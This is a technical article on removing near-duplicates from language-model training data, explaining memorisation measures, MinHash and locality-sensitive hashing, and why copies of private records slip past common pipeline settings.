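# Removing near-duplicates from training data to stop language models repeating private records, and what locality-sensitive hashing misses

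## Memorisation, duplicates and the idea of removing them

Deduplication is the removal of repeated text from a language model's training data. It saves computing time and keeps test questions out of the training set. It also matters for privacy and copyright, because a model is more likely to repeat a passage word for word when its training data contain many copies of it. Researchers call this verbatim regurgitation. It does little harm when the passage is a software licence, but it can do a good deal when somebody owns the copyright or when the passage is a private record, meaning text about an identifiable person or a confidential matter, such as contact details, a clinical note or an email. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and a blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes an exhibit in the case in which GPT-4, prompted with the opening sentences of Times articles, produced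 substantial portions of the rest.

### Why repetition raises the probability of a passage

A language model reads text as tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. For any stretch of text it gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

The probability that a model produces a whole passage is the product of its per-token probabilities, so small gains per token can raise it a great deal. A model that gives each of fifty tokens a probability of 0.9 will produce the whole passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about three times in five.

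Training adjusts a language model's parameters (its internal weights) to raise the probability of the training corpus. In effect, it maximises the sum of the log-probabilities of all the passages, so a passage that occurs ten times is counted ten times. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models reproduce duplicated passages far more than in proportion to the number of copies. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often each training sequence appeared. A sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared on average about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. They did not explain why the increase was so steep, though the repeated counting during training may be part of the reason.

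Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found the same trend in the GPT-Neo models, the largest of which has 6 billion parameters. The models could exactly complete a larger share of the sequences that had more copies in the training data. They could also complete some sequences with only a few copies, and the paper concluded that deduplication will not prevent leakage perfectly. The Stanford AI Lab group inserted chosen sequences at a fixed frequency during a model's training, and found that a sequence needed a fair number of repetitions before the model reproduced it verbatim. If repetition contributes this much to memorisation, removing duplicates should reduce it.

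### Four ways of measuring memorisation

Memorisation is a model's retention of a particular training passage, and it shows in the model's output or in the probability the model assigns to the passage. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy and memorisation, treats the usual measures as one family, in which each measure compares the model's probability for a text with a reference. The measures use different references and different rules for deciding whether a text was memorised, and in practice these differences can completely change the result.

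The simplest test for memorisation is to let the model write with no prompt and check its output for training text, though this misses any memorised text the model doesn't happen to produce. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, generated 100,000 samples this way and counted a token as memorised if it was part of a 50-token sequence that appears word for word in the training data.

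A tester can check whether a model has memorised a particular passage by prompting it with the passage's real opening and seeing whether it continues as the original does. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789", and the number is extractable if the model completes the first four words with those digits. Extraction means recovering training text from a model by prompting or sampling it. An earlier, largely unprompted search of GPT-2 found about 600 memorised examples, which showed only that the model had memorised at least 0.00000015% of its dataset. Using real openings as prompts, Carlini and colleagues estimated that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, had memorised at least 1% of its dataset. The models and corpora differ, so the method does not explain the whole gap, but prompt length alone has a large effect. In a test set deliberately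 weighted towards repeated text, GPT-J correctly completed 33% of sequences when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

Most tests of this kind use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token. One wrong turn and the passage is lost. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show a case where the top choice of the model Pythia 12B matched the original for 36 tokens and the correct 37th token ranked second. The greedy test recorded a failure. Under ordinary random sampling the same model produced the full original 16.2% of the time, so a user who kept asking would need about six tries. If q is the chance of the passage in one try, the number of tries n that gives at least a chance p of seeing it once is

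n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

which for this passage comes to 14 tries for a 90% chance.

An exact-match test also misses memorised text if the model changes a comma. Neel and Chang (2023), in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, note that almost all studies of memorisation use exact matching because it is simple and takes little compute, even though two spaces between words are enough to prevent a match. Tests of approximate reproduction allow some edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from its training data. They counted a 50-token continuation as a match if it was exact or within five token edits of the original.

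| | Greedy decoding | Random sampling (chance of at least 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| Within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest for the same model and text. Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained scored near zero on all four tests.

Membership inference uses a model's probabilities to guess whether a passage was in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes this as a one-bit question, whereas extraction produces the text itself. Passages that are easy to identify as training data can still be hard to extract. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a model with 140 million parameters, using 128 other models for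 comparison. Of the 1,000 passages their test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. They could extract none of these in practice; the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Conversely, Kandpal and colleagues found that three membership tests did little better than chance at telling new text from passages that a model had generated and that occur once in its training data.

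So a low score means one procedure found little, and others may find more. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, give perhaps the clearest case. They compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gives to a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the training data. A passage counted as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than every passage of the newer book's own prose. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but it would reliably produce only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts.

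High scores can also mislead, especially on short passages. For ten-token continuations of Wikipedia text, Cooper and colleagues measured a success rate of 7.54% on training passages and a false-positive rate of 1.84% on passages the model could not have memorised. The Stanford AI Lab post describes a list of medical abbreviations that Pythia 6.9B completes exactly, though it occurs only once in the training data. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that passage, also completes it, so the exact completion does not show that the model memorised the list from that single copy. The clean way to check is to compare the model with one trained without the passage. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this approach as counterfactual memorisation. Retraining a large model for every passage is far too expensive, so researchers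 leave out whole subsets of the data at a time.

### Where the copies come from

People often copy text, mostly for ordinary reasons. News agencies syndicate their stories, and Lee and colleagues found two versions of one story that differ only in their openings, "MINEOLA, N.Y." in one and "(AP)" in the other. Travel sites fill a template with different cities and dates. Mirror sites repeat whole collections of pages. An email reply usually includes the message it answers, so a thread of ten replies may hold ten more copies of the first sender's phone number, each with different text around it. Clinicians copy earlier notes into new ones, and Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Gabriel and colleagues on highly similar notes in large clinical datasets.

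The share of near-duplicates varies with the kind of text. In the same study, they made up 0.39% of documents in English Wikipedia, 3.04% in C4 (360 million web documents) and 13.63% in RealNews (news articles). One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in C4. For the web before any cleaning, *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (2021) cites earlier studies by Fetterly and colleagues that put near-duplicates at 30% of pages.

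An exact duplicate is a passage or document identical to another. A near-duplicate, called a "fuzzy duplicate" in some papers, shares most but not all of its text with another. A developer must also choose how large a unit to remove. Document-level deduplication drops a whole document if it matches another closely enough. Sequence-level deduplication cuts repeated stretches out of documents and leaves the rest, usually requiring an exact match of 50 tokens or more. Lee and colleagues built a tool for each. Their sequence-level tool sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts repeated passages next to each other.

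Both approaches miss some copies. If a name or date changes every thirty tokens in a form letter, its copies share no exact run of fifty tokens, so the sequence-level tool misses them, though a document-level comparison may well catch them. A document-level comparison misses a paragraph of contact details repeated at the foot of a hundred unrelated pages, which the sequence-level tool can catch. Kandpal and colleagues counted millions of 400-character sequences with ten or more copies in C4 and in OpenWebText, another web corpus, although the makers of both had already removed duplicate documents.

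### From web search to training corpora

Near-duplicate search at scale began with search engines. In *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* (1997), Broder, Glassman and colleagues grouped about 30 million pages that AltaVista had collected the year before. At a similarity of 50% or more, they found 3.6 million clusters containing 12.3 million documents in total. They had in mind uses such as filtering search results, finding pages that had moved and identifying violations of intellectual property rights. Software engineers later used related techniques to find cloned code in large code bases. By 2021, language-model developers had also adopted the method. The makers of PanGu-α, a large Chinese-language model, had cleaned its training data with MinHash, and Lee and colleagues had released their tools for English corpora.

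The method treats a document as a set of shingles, which are runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. Take two sentences from clinical notes, with shingles of three words:

- A: The patient reports mild chest pain after climbing stairs.
- B: The patient reports severe chest pain after climbing stairs.

Each sentence has nine words and so seven shingles. Four occur in both: "the patient reports", "chest pain after", "pain after climbing" and "after climbing stairs". The other three in each sentence contain the word that differs. Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles two documents share, divided by the number found in either:

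J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 4 / (7 + 7 − 4) = 0.4

Developers usually set a similarity threshold, often 0.8, above which two documents count as duplicates. These two sentences score far below it, though only one word in nine differs. A one-word difference lowers the score less in longer texts. If two 500-word notes differ by one word in the middle, and no shingle repeats within a note, they share 495 of their 501 distinct shingles and score 0.99.

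Comparing every pair of documents in a corpus of hundreds of millions would take far too long. MinHash reduces each document's set of shingles to a small signature, and LSH sorts the signatures so that similar documents tend to end up in the same bucket, but this method misses some pairs that a full comparison would catch.

In the first experiments, removing near-copies in this way cut memorised output roughly tenfold. However, the experiments counted all repeated text alike, and a result that holds for a wedding blurb with 61,036 copies may not hold for a phone number with four, so the effect on private records and copyrighted text is unclear. The remaining risk also depends on whether models still memorise the copies that the search misses. If only exact repetition matters, a stray near-copy would add little. But if near-copies reinforce one another, ten versions of a clinical note, each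 0.7 similar to the next, could all fall below a removal threshold of 0.8, stay in the training data and leave the patient nearly as exposed as before.

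## How MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing find near-copies, and how often they miss

*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a search for near-copies among 12.7 billion web documents. That collection contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a computer comparing a billion pairs every second would need about 2,500 years to check them all. MinHash and LSH avoid almost all of these comparisons. OpenAI used the approach to prepare training data for GPT-3, according to Made of Bugs' *Finding near-duplicates with Jaccard similarity and MinHash*. Whether the method finds a given pair depends partly on chance, but anyone who knows the settings can calculate the odds.

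### From shingles to a signature

MinHash first turns each document into its set of shingles. A hash function then gives each shingle a random-looking number, which is the same in every document that contains that shingle. MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each document.

The two clinical sentences from earlier, A with "mild" chest pain and B with "severe", share four of their ten distinct shingles. The numbers below are invented examples of what two different hash functions might produce.

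| Shingle | Found in | Hash function 1 | Hash function 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the patient reports | both | 62 | 31 |
| patient reports mild | A | 45 | 9 |
| reports mild chest | A | 88 | 74 |
| mild chest pain | A | 27 | 56 |
| patient reports severe | B | 71 | 40 |
| reports severe chest | B | 33 | 95 |
| severe chest pain | B | 90 | 22 |
| chest pain after | both | 14 | 67 |
| pain after climbing | both | 53 | 83 |
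| after climbing stairs | both | 79 | 48 |

With hash function 1, the smallest number in the table is 14. It belongs to a shingle found in both sentences, so both have the same minimum, 14. With hash function 2, the smallest number is 9, which belongs to a shingle found only in A, so A's minimum is 9 and B's is 22.

The two minimums agree exactly when the shingle with the smallest number overall is one that both sentences contain. A random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the ten shingles, and four of the ten are in both, so the chance of agreement is 4/10. That is also the Jaccard similarity of the two sentences. The same argument works for any two documents. If h is the hash function and s the Jaccard similarity, then

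P(min h(A) = min h(B)) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = s

apart from the rare case in which two different shingles get the same number.

Comparing one minimum from each document shows only whether the two match, so MinHash repeats the procedure with k different hash functions. The k minimums form the document's signature. The share of positions in which two signatures agree estimates the documents' similarity, s, with a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a Somali web corpus, calculates that with 64 hash functions the estimate is typically off by about 0.06 at a similarity of 0.5. With 9,000 functions the error would be about 0.005.

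### Bands, buckets and the chance of a match

Signatures are quick to compare, but there are still far too many pairs to compare them all. LSH splits each signature into b bands of r values and combines the values in each band into a single key. Documents with the same key for the same band go into the same bucket, and two documents become candidates if they share at least one bucket. Sorting the keys finds all the shared buckets without going through every pair.

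The probability that a pair becomes a candidate follows in three steps. One value agrees with probability s, so all r values of a band agree with probability s^r. The band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. What remains is the chance that at least one band matches:

P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

With 20 bands of 13 values each, two documents with a similarity of 0.8 match in any given band with probability 0.8¹³, or about 0.055. The probability that no band matches is 0.945²⁰, or about 0.32, so LSH finds the pair about 68% of the time. Longer bands make matches rarer at every similarity, and more bands make them more common. With many long bands, LSH finds nearly all pairs above some similarity and few below it.

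The letters b and r don't mean the same thing in every paper. *PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026), which describes a system for deduplicating corpora that keep growing, uses B for the number of bands and R for the number of values in each. Lee and colleagues swap the two, so their b = 20 is the number of values in each band and their r = 450 is the number of bands. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a corpus of mathematical web pages, also swaps them, with b = 13 and r = 20. A developer who entered those two values into a program that uses *PUFFER*'s convention would get 13 bands of 20 values instead of 20 bands of 13. At a similarity of 0.8, the program would find 14% of pairs instead of 68%, without showing an error message.

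Ai2's *Duplodocus CLI*, the manual for the tool used in Olmo 3's deduplication, wrongly describes more bands as "stricter matching". By the formula, an additional band can only add candidates. NVIDIA's *Fuzzy Duplicate Removal*, the manual page for a rival tool, correctly describes matching as stricter with fewer bands or more values in each band.

### From candidates to deleted documents

Some pipelines delete documents that share a bucket without checking them further. In *LSHBloom*, Khan, Underwood and colleagues (2024) describe a system in which a match in any one band marks a document as a duplicate. Other pipelines verify each candidate pair first. Lee and colleagues calculated the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair. If it was above 0.8, they calculated the edit similarity, which is one minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer document, and treated the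 pair as duplicates only if that was also above 0.8. Verification protects against wrongful deletion but cannot find duplicate pairs that LSH never proposed, a limitation that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges for its own pipeline.

The last step is usually clustering. The pipeline links every accepted pair, treats each connected group as a cluster, and keeps one document from each cluster. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, keep the first document their program encounters, while Ai2 keeps the most recently crawled.

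Clusters can contain documents that never matched each other. If A matches B and B matches C, all three end up in one cluster, even if A and C are very different. This helps with an email thread or a clinical note copied forward from visit to visit, because the whole series can be reduced to one version. But it can also group thousands of unrelated pages that have the same cookie notice. For that reason, Yang and colleagues don't build clusters. Their system goes through the buckets of each band separately and keeps only the document with the lowest identification number in each bucket. If B is the only connection between A and C and has the highest number, the system deletes B and keeps both A and C, whereas clustering would have kept only one of the three.

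### Six settings that aim at 0.8

When a pipeline "uses a threshold of 0.8", the share of pairs above that similarity that it removes depends on the bands, though a developer may well assume that it removes them all. Six settings that all target 0.8 show how much this share varies.

Lee and colleagues used 450 bands of 20 hash functions each, or 9,000 in total. Alrashed and Orabona used 14 bands of 8 on Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web text, the same setting as in FineWeb, a large English web corpus. Ai2 used 26 bands of 11 for the web pages in Olmo 3. Kocur (2026) used 8 bands of 8 for *Wieszcz-XIX*, a corpus of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used 20 bands of 13. The popular Python library datasketch sets the bands automatically. For a threshold of 0.8 with 128 hash functions, it uses 9 bands of 13 and leaves eleven functions unused. The table gives the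 probability that a pair becomes a candidate, recalculated from the formula for every row.

| Setting | Similarity 0.7 | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 bands of 20 (Lee and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.995 | about 1 |
| 14 bands of 8 (Alrashed and Orabona) | 0.56 | 0.92 | about 1 |
| 26 bands of 11 (*Olmo 3*) | 0.41 | 0.90 | about 1 |
| 8 bands of 8 (Kocur) | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
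| 20 bands of 13 (Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues) | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.997 |
| 9 bands of 13 (datasketch default) | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

At a similarity of 0.8, one pipeline misses 0.5% of pairs and another misses 60%, although both could truthfully report the same threshold.

"Threshold" has more than one meaning here. NVIDIA gives a rule of thumb that puts the threshold at about (1/b)^(1/r), where b is the number of bands and r is the number of rows in each. For 20 bands of 13 this comes to 0.79, which fits the description of that setting as one for 0.8. The detection formula shows that a pair with exactly this similarity has about a 64% chance of being found, for any reasonable number of bands. Datasketch instead chooses the setting with the smallest total error, and by default it gives equal weight to missed pairs above the threshold and unwanted candidates below it. Equal weighting is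 sensible for general use but seems wrong for private records, at least where a verification step follows, because an unwanted candidate then requires only one more comparison, while a missed pair leaves somebody's record in the corpus.

Projects also reuse default settings. The 20 bands of 13 hashes are the default in NVIDIA's NeMo Curator software, which Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used for their mathematical corpus. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), which describes a model for the energy industry, used the same software and bands. Kocur reports the detection probabilities for his own setting and calls his count of duplicates a lower bound.

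The share of all near-duplicates that a pipeline misses depends on how similar the real pairs are, so the figures above can't give it. At a similarity of 0.95, even the datasketch default finds 99.8% of pairs. The weak settings therefore miss little if most copies differ only in a date or a page footer, but they miss a lot if many pairs have a similarity around 0.8. Thresholds also aren't directly comparable between pipelines, since 0.8 on runs of five characters allows more editing than 0.8 on runs of five words.

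### Why one copy of ten is harder to miss than one of two

The table describes pairs, and a copy is most likely to be missed when it has only one other copy to match. If a record has two copies with a similarity of 0.8, a pipeline using 9 bands of 13 fails to match them 60% of the time. With ten equally similar copies, each has nine others to match. If the nine chances were independent, a copy would miss all of them with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

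The comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same copy's signature. The effect can be large. Suppose ten copies share a common text and each has its own small edits. For every pair to have a similarity of 0.8, one shingle in nine must be unique to its copy. If a unique shingle supplies any of the 13 values in a band, that band cannot match any other copy. The probability that a band is unaffected by the edits is (8/9)¹³, about 0.22. The chance that all nine bands are affected is therefore (1 − 0.22)⁹, about 11%, and a copy with no unaffected bands matches nothing, however many other copies there are. Sometimes a copy has an unaffected band, but the same band is affected in every other copy. Including those cases, a copy has about a 15% chance of matching none of the others.

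Under these assumptions, between one and two of the ten copies would, on average, stay in the corpus unlinked, besides the one the pipeline keeps on purpose. This rate is far lower than you would expect from the pairwise figure, but far higher than the 1% from the independence argument. Using more bands reduces it. With 20 bands of 13, the same calculation gives a 1.4% chance that a copy stays unlinked.

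Most groups in real corpora are small, though. Lee and colleagues found that most near-duplicate clusters in C4, 1.8 million of them, were single pairs, while 280 clusters had more than 5,000 documents each and the largest had 250,933. Missing a pair leaves two copies instead of one, which adds little to the risk of verbatim regurgitation if repetition is what drives it. Larger groups matter most for memorisation, but their copies also have the most chances to be caught. The difficult cases are in between, where a record has perhaps five to fifty versions, each edited a little differently.

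### Too few hashes and rough verification

The number of bands times their length cannot exceed the number of hash functions, and each function adds computation for every shingle in the corpus. *MinHash + LSH*, the documentation of the open-source library text-dedup, recommends starting with 128 or 256 functions and contrasts this with the 9,000 in some research papers. Lee and colleagues also tried a smaller version, with 800 functions in 40 bands of 20, but for a threshold of 0.9. It finds 99% of pairs at that similarity but would find only 37% at 0.8.

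With a small number of hash functions, reducing misses increases false alarms. Kocur and SomaliWeb both used 64. Kocur's 8 bands of 8 find 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8. SomaliWeb's 16 bands of 4 find 99.98% of them (the paper misprints this as 98.4%), but also flag 64% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. SomaliWeb then calculated the exact Jaccard similarity of every candidate pair and discarded those below 0.8. This is practical for a corpus of about a million documents, but for billions, checking so many candidates would bring back much of the computation that LSH is meant to avoid.

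Verification can also lose true pairs if it estimates their similarity instead of computing it exactly. Alrashed and Orabona kept a candidate pair only if its estimated similarity, calculated from the same 112 hash values, was above 0.8. For a pair with a true similarity of exactly 0.8, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so the pair passes only about half the time, although LSH proposes it 92% of the time. At 0.85, about 93% of pairs pass. Some pairs below the threshold would also pass, including about 11% of those at 0.75.

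The EnergyGPT developers also saved time by choosing about 10% of the documents in each bucket at random as anchors and comparing the other documents only with those. They marked a document as a duplicate if its similarity to an anchor was above 0.8. In a large bucket, there is a 19% chance that at least one of any two given documents is an anchor. This hardly matters for a bucket of a hundred copies of one press release, since every copy will be compared with an anchor that resembles it. But two versions of a private letter in a bucket of otherwise unrelated documents would probably never be compared, and the detection formula doesn't account for this.

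### What Olmo 3's shards leave behind

The Olmo 3 pipeline is among the best documented. Ai2 started with 38.7 billion web documents and removed exact duplicates across the entire collection by comparing a 128-bit hash of each document's text, which left 12.7 billion. It then split these into 32 shards and ran MinHash on each shard separately, with shingles of five tokens.

Within a shard, Ai2 linked all documents that had a bucket in common and then checked the resulting clusters. In clusters of fewer than 500 documents, it calculated the Jaccard similarity of every pair, using shingles of three tokens instead of the five used for LSH. One altered token changes five shingles of length five but only three of length three. If a pair with scattered one-token edits scores 0.8 in the check, it therefore scores only about 0.69 on the longer shingles. At that similarity, the 26 bands of 11 find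 a pair only about 35% of the time, so many pairs that would pass the check never reach it.

A full comparison of clusters of 500 or more documents would have taken a lot of compute, so Ai2 ran MinHash on them again with 200 bands of 31 hashes each. This setting finds 18% of pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, 73% at 0.85 and nearly all at 0.9. It breaks up clusters linked only by boilerplate. Some true near-copies may also drop out of their clusters, though each copy in a group that large has hundreds of others it could match.

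Sharding probably costs more than any of this. Two near-copies in different shards never meet, however similar they are. The paper describes the shards as "of approximately equal size" and does not say how Ai2 decided which document went where, and the tool's manual does not settle it either. If the assignment was random, two copies had a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard. With n near-copies and perfect matching inside every shard, one copy survives in each shard that received any, so the expected number of survivors is

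32 × (1 − (31/32)ⁿ)

| Near-copies before | Expected survivors after |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 30.7 |
| 10,000 | 32 |

Deduplicating within random shards would cut a mass-produced travel advertisement from thousands of near-copies to 32, but would leave nearly all the versions of a record that has ten. This problem doesn't affect exact copies, because Ai2 removed them before dividing the collection.

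The typical case may not have been so bad. The MinHash stage removed about 24% of the documents. With random shards, even a corpus made up entirely of groups of twenty near-copies would lose only 25%, and many web pages have no near-copy at all. So either very large groups were common or the assignment kept many copies together. Sorting by website, for example, would put repeated crawls of one page in the same shard but would still scatter a news story syndicated to thirty newspapers. Without knowing the assignment rule, we can't tell which kinds of text benefited.

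Two later steps affect the near-copies that survive. Ai2 removed repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more, but again only within separate shards (56 according to the appendix, 57 according to the main text). If documents were divided randomly into 56 shards, two given near-copies would land in the same one 1.8% of the time. When it assembled the final training mix, Ai2 also deliberately repeated documents that its quality classifier rated highly. In the paper's example, the top 5% appear seven times each. If ten near-copies of one document were all in that group and 8.7 of them survived, the model would train on about 61 copies.

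Ai2 deduplicated Olmo 3's academic PDFs using FineWeb's settings, with a target similarity of 0.75, and left out the pairwise check. Those settings find 77% of pairs with a similarity of 0.75. This step removed 2.3% of the PDFs.

Other developers have avoided the losses from sharding. *The Nordic Pile* (2023), a corpus of Nordic languages, was also divided into shards, but its developers deduplicated each shard and then every pair of shards. With 32 shards, that would mean 496 additional comparisons. Yang and colleagues keep the band keys in sorted files on disk, so that each new batch of documents can be checked against all earlier ones. The usual approach holds the index in memory, and in their test it needed about 6.5 kilobytes per document and exceeded a limit of 900 gigabytes after 174 million documents. Their method used 128 bytes per document on disk and indexed a billion documents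 in 1 hour 45 minutes, not counting the time to compute the signatures. Their company, Zyphra, has used it on more than 30 billion documents, over twice the number that Ai2 divided into shards.

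## Which near-copies fall below the threshold

Even a pipeline that compared every pair of documents and found every match above a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 would leave many near-copies in the corpus, because changing a few words can lower a pair's similarity below that threshold.

### How few changes it takes

A changed token alters every shingle that contains it. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, the paper that defined the measure, noted that one change affects w shingles if each shingle is w tokens long. A text of 100 tokens has 96 shingles of five tokens. Suppose a copy has R changed tokens, well away from each other and from the ends. It loses 5R of the original's shingles and gains 5R new ones, so

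J = (96 − 5R) / (96 + 5R)

The same reasoning works for longer shingles. Some developers use 13 tokens, which gives 88 shingles.

| Changed tokens in 100 | Similarity, 5-token shingles | Similarity, 13-token shingles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0 |

Three changes in a hundred tokens take the copy below 0.8, and with 13-token shingles one change does. Edit similarity gives a very different picture: the copy with four changes scores 0.96. Lee and colleagues check edit similarity only after the Jaccard test, so this copy would never get that far. (Banded hashing does propose some pairs below 0.8, and pipelines that skip verification delete those anyway.)

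In longer texts, the score depends on how densely the changes fall. A copy of equal length scores 0.8 or more only if at most one in nine of its shingles has changed. With five-word shingles, that allows one isolated change every 45 words. Character shingles can allow more changes. Replacing a five-letter word alters nine of the five-character shingles that Alrashed and Orabona used, so a copy can have roughly one new word in fourteen and still reach 0.8. With the 24-character shingles that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used, the limit is about one in 42.

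Changes close together lower the similarity less than scattered ones, because they fall in many of the same shingles. In the 100-token text, four adjacent changes alter eight five-token shingles and give a similarity of 0.85, compared with twenty shingles and 0.66 when the changes are spread out. Changing the first word alters only one shingle. So a letter with a new address block at the top may well count as a duplicate, even if the same number of new words scattered through it would put it below the threshold.

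Copies that people edit separately are less similar to each other than to the original. If two people each change two words of the same text in different places, each copy scores 0.81 against the original, but the copies differ in four places and score 0.66 against each other. Clustering can still join them through the original, but only if the original is in the corpus.

### A record inside a longer page

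A copy can also escape without a single change. Suppose two web pages of 800 tokens each include the same 60-token record, such as a person's contact details, and have nothing else in common. The record has 56 five-token shingles and each page has 796, so the similarity of the pages is

J = 56 / (796 + 796 − 56) ≈ 0.04

Broder defined a second measure for partial copies. The containment of A in B is the share of A's shingles that also occur in B:

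C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The record's containment in either page is 1, but its Jaccard similarity with a page is only 0.07, because Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. A document less than 80% as long as another therefore cannot reach 0.8, even if the longer one contains every word of it.

*LSH Ensemble* (Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which Jaccard similarity and containment rank two lists in opposite order. The query is the set {Ontario, Toronto}. The short list has three provinces, including Ontario, and the long list has twelve places, including both Ontario and Toronto. Jaccard similarity is higher for the short list, 0.25 to 0.17 (the paper misprints the second figure as 0.083), while containment is higher for the long one, 1 to 0.5.

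Containment is harder to search for at scale. *GB-KMV* (2018), a paper on containment search, cites a proof that no family of locality-sensitive hash functions can exist for it. Shrivastava and Li (2014), in *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing*, worked around this by padding the indexed sets with dummy values, but Zhu and colleagues observed that the padding lowers recall when set sizes are very uneven. Their own method, which groups the sets by size, searched 262 million of them in under three seconds per query. It would not solve the problem of the two web pages, though, because each page contains just 7% of the other. A containment search finds the record only if the record is also a document in its own right.

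Sequence-level deduplication would cut the record from one of the two pages because they share an unbroken run of 60 tokens. But if one copy has a different token anywhere from the 11th to the 50th position, such as a corrected digit in a phone number, the matching run on each side is shorter than the required 50 tokens, and both copies stay.

If a copy of a 100-token document has two evenly spaced changes, the 50-token rule misses it, although the Jaccard similarity is still 0.81. With three changes, both methods miss it. In practice, the two methods often flag the same documents. Of the documents that Lee and colleagues removed from C4 with their document-level method, 77% also had a 50-token match.

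Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, deliberately made copies like these to let copyright owners plant altered versions of a passage that would survive a developer's cleaning and that a model would still memorise. Each planted passage was 100 tokens long and had ten versions. To avoid the 50-token rule, each version needed eight changes if they were placed at random, but only four if each block of 25 tokens contained one, since no unchanged run could then reach 50. Such pairs also arise unplanned. In the Pile, a widely used training corpus, almost 30% of the sequences that had exact duplicates also had at least one near-duplicate within four token replacements.

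### How copies of a private record come to differ

The table sorts the escaping copies by cause. The people in it are fictional, and the similarities assume five-word shingles.

| Cause | Example | Jaccard similarity | Is there an unchanged run of 50 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting and scanning errors | A clinic scans Ines Marlow's 300-word referral letter, and the software misreads one word in twenty | 0.63 | Probably |
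| Abridgement | A newspaper prints the first 250 words of Joel Trant's 400-word witness statement | 0.62 | Yes |
| Quotation in longer pages | Two 800-token forum pages quote the same 60-token message with Dana Whitlock's address | 0.04 | Yes |
| Updated version | A nurse copies yesterday's 200-word note on Omar Selby, changes six scattered readings and rewrites the last 40 words | 0.47 | Not if the readings are evenly spread |
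| Record shorter than the matching length | Two otherwise different staff lists include "Tomas Wren, 14 Alder Row, 555-0148" | Near 0 | No |
| Paraphrase | "Okafor told her manager she was being treated for depression" becomes "Her boss learned of Okafor's depression" | 0 | No |
| Translation | Leila Haddad's asylum statement appears in Arabic on one site and in English on another | Near 0 | No |

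Scanning errors are a serious problem for this method because they tend to be scattered. Kocur measured 4.7 word errors per hundred words on legible passages of old Polish print. If such errors fall independently, a scan has a similarity of about 0.65 with a perfect transcription and about 0.45 with a second scan of the same page. Two scans would each need fewer than about 1.2 errors per hundred words to reach 0.8. Real errors probably cluster, which raises the similarity, but Kocur's corpus does contain near-copies that fall below the threshold. After deduplication at 0.8, he checked 2,944 documents against the rest of the corpus and found 51 with at least 90% of their shingles elsewhere in it. These included issues of the same newspaper under two catalogue numbers, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, and books that two libraries had each scanned.

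Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, had people identify reprints of the same articles on old American front pages. The reprints had an average similarity of only 0.23 on five-word shingles, and 19% of pairs had no run of ten words in common. This was partly because of scanning errors, but also because local editors cut stories to fit the space and some scans lacked an article's opening because the text continued on an inside page. Newspaper scans from 1930 are noisier than most web text, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a modern crawl. But Silcock and colleagues also found websites that make small edits to news stories before republishing them.

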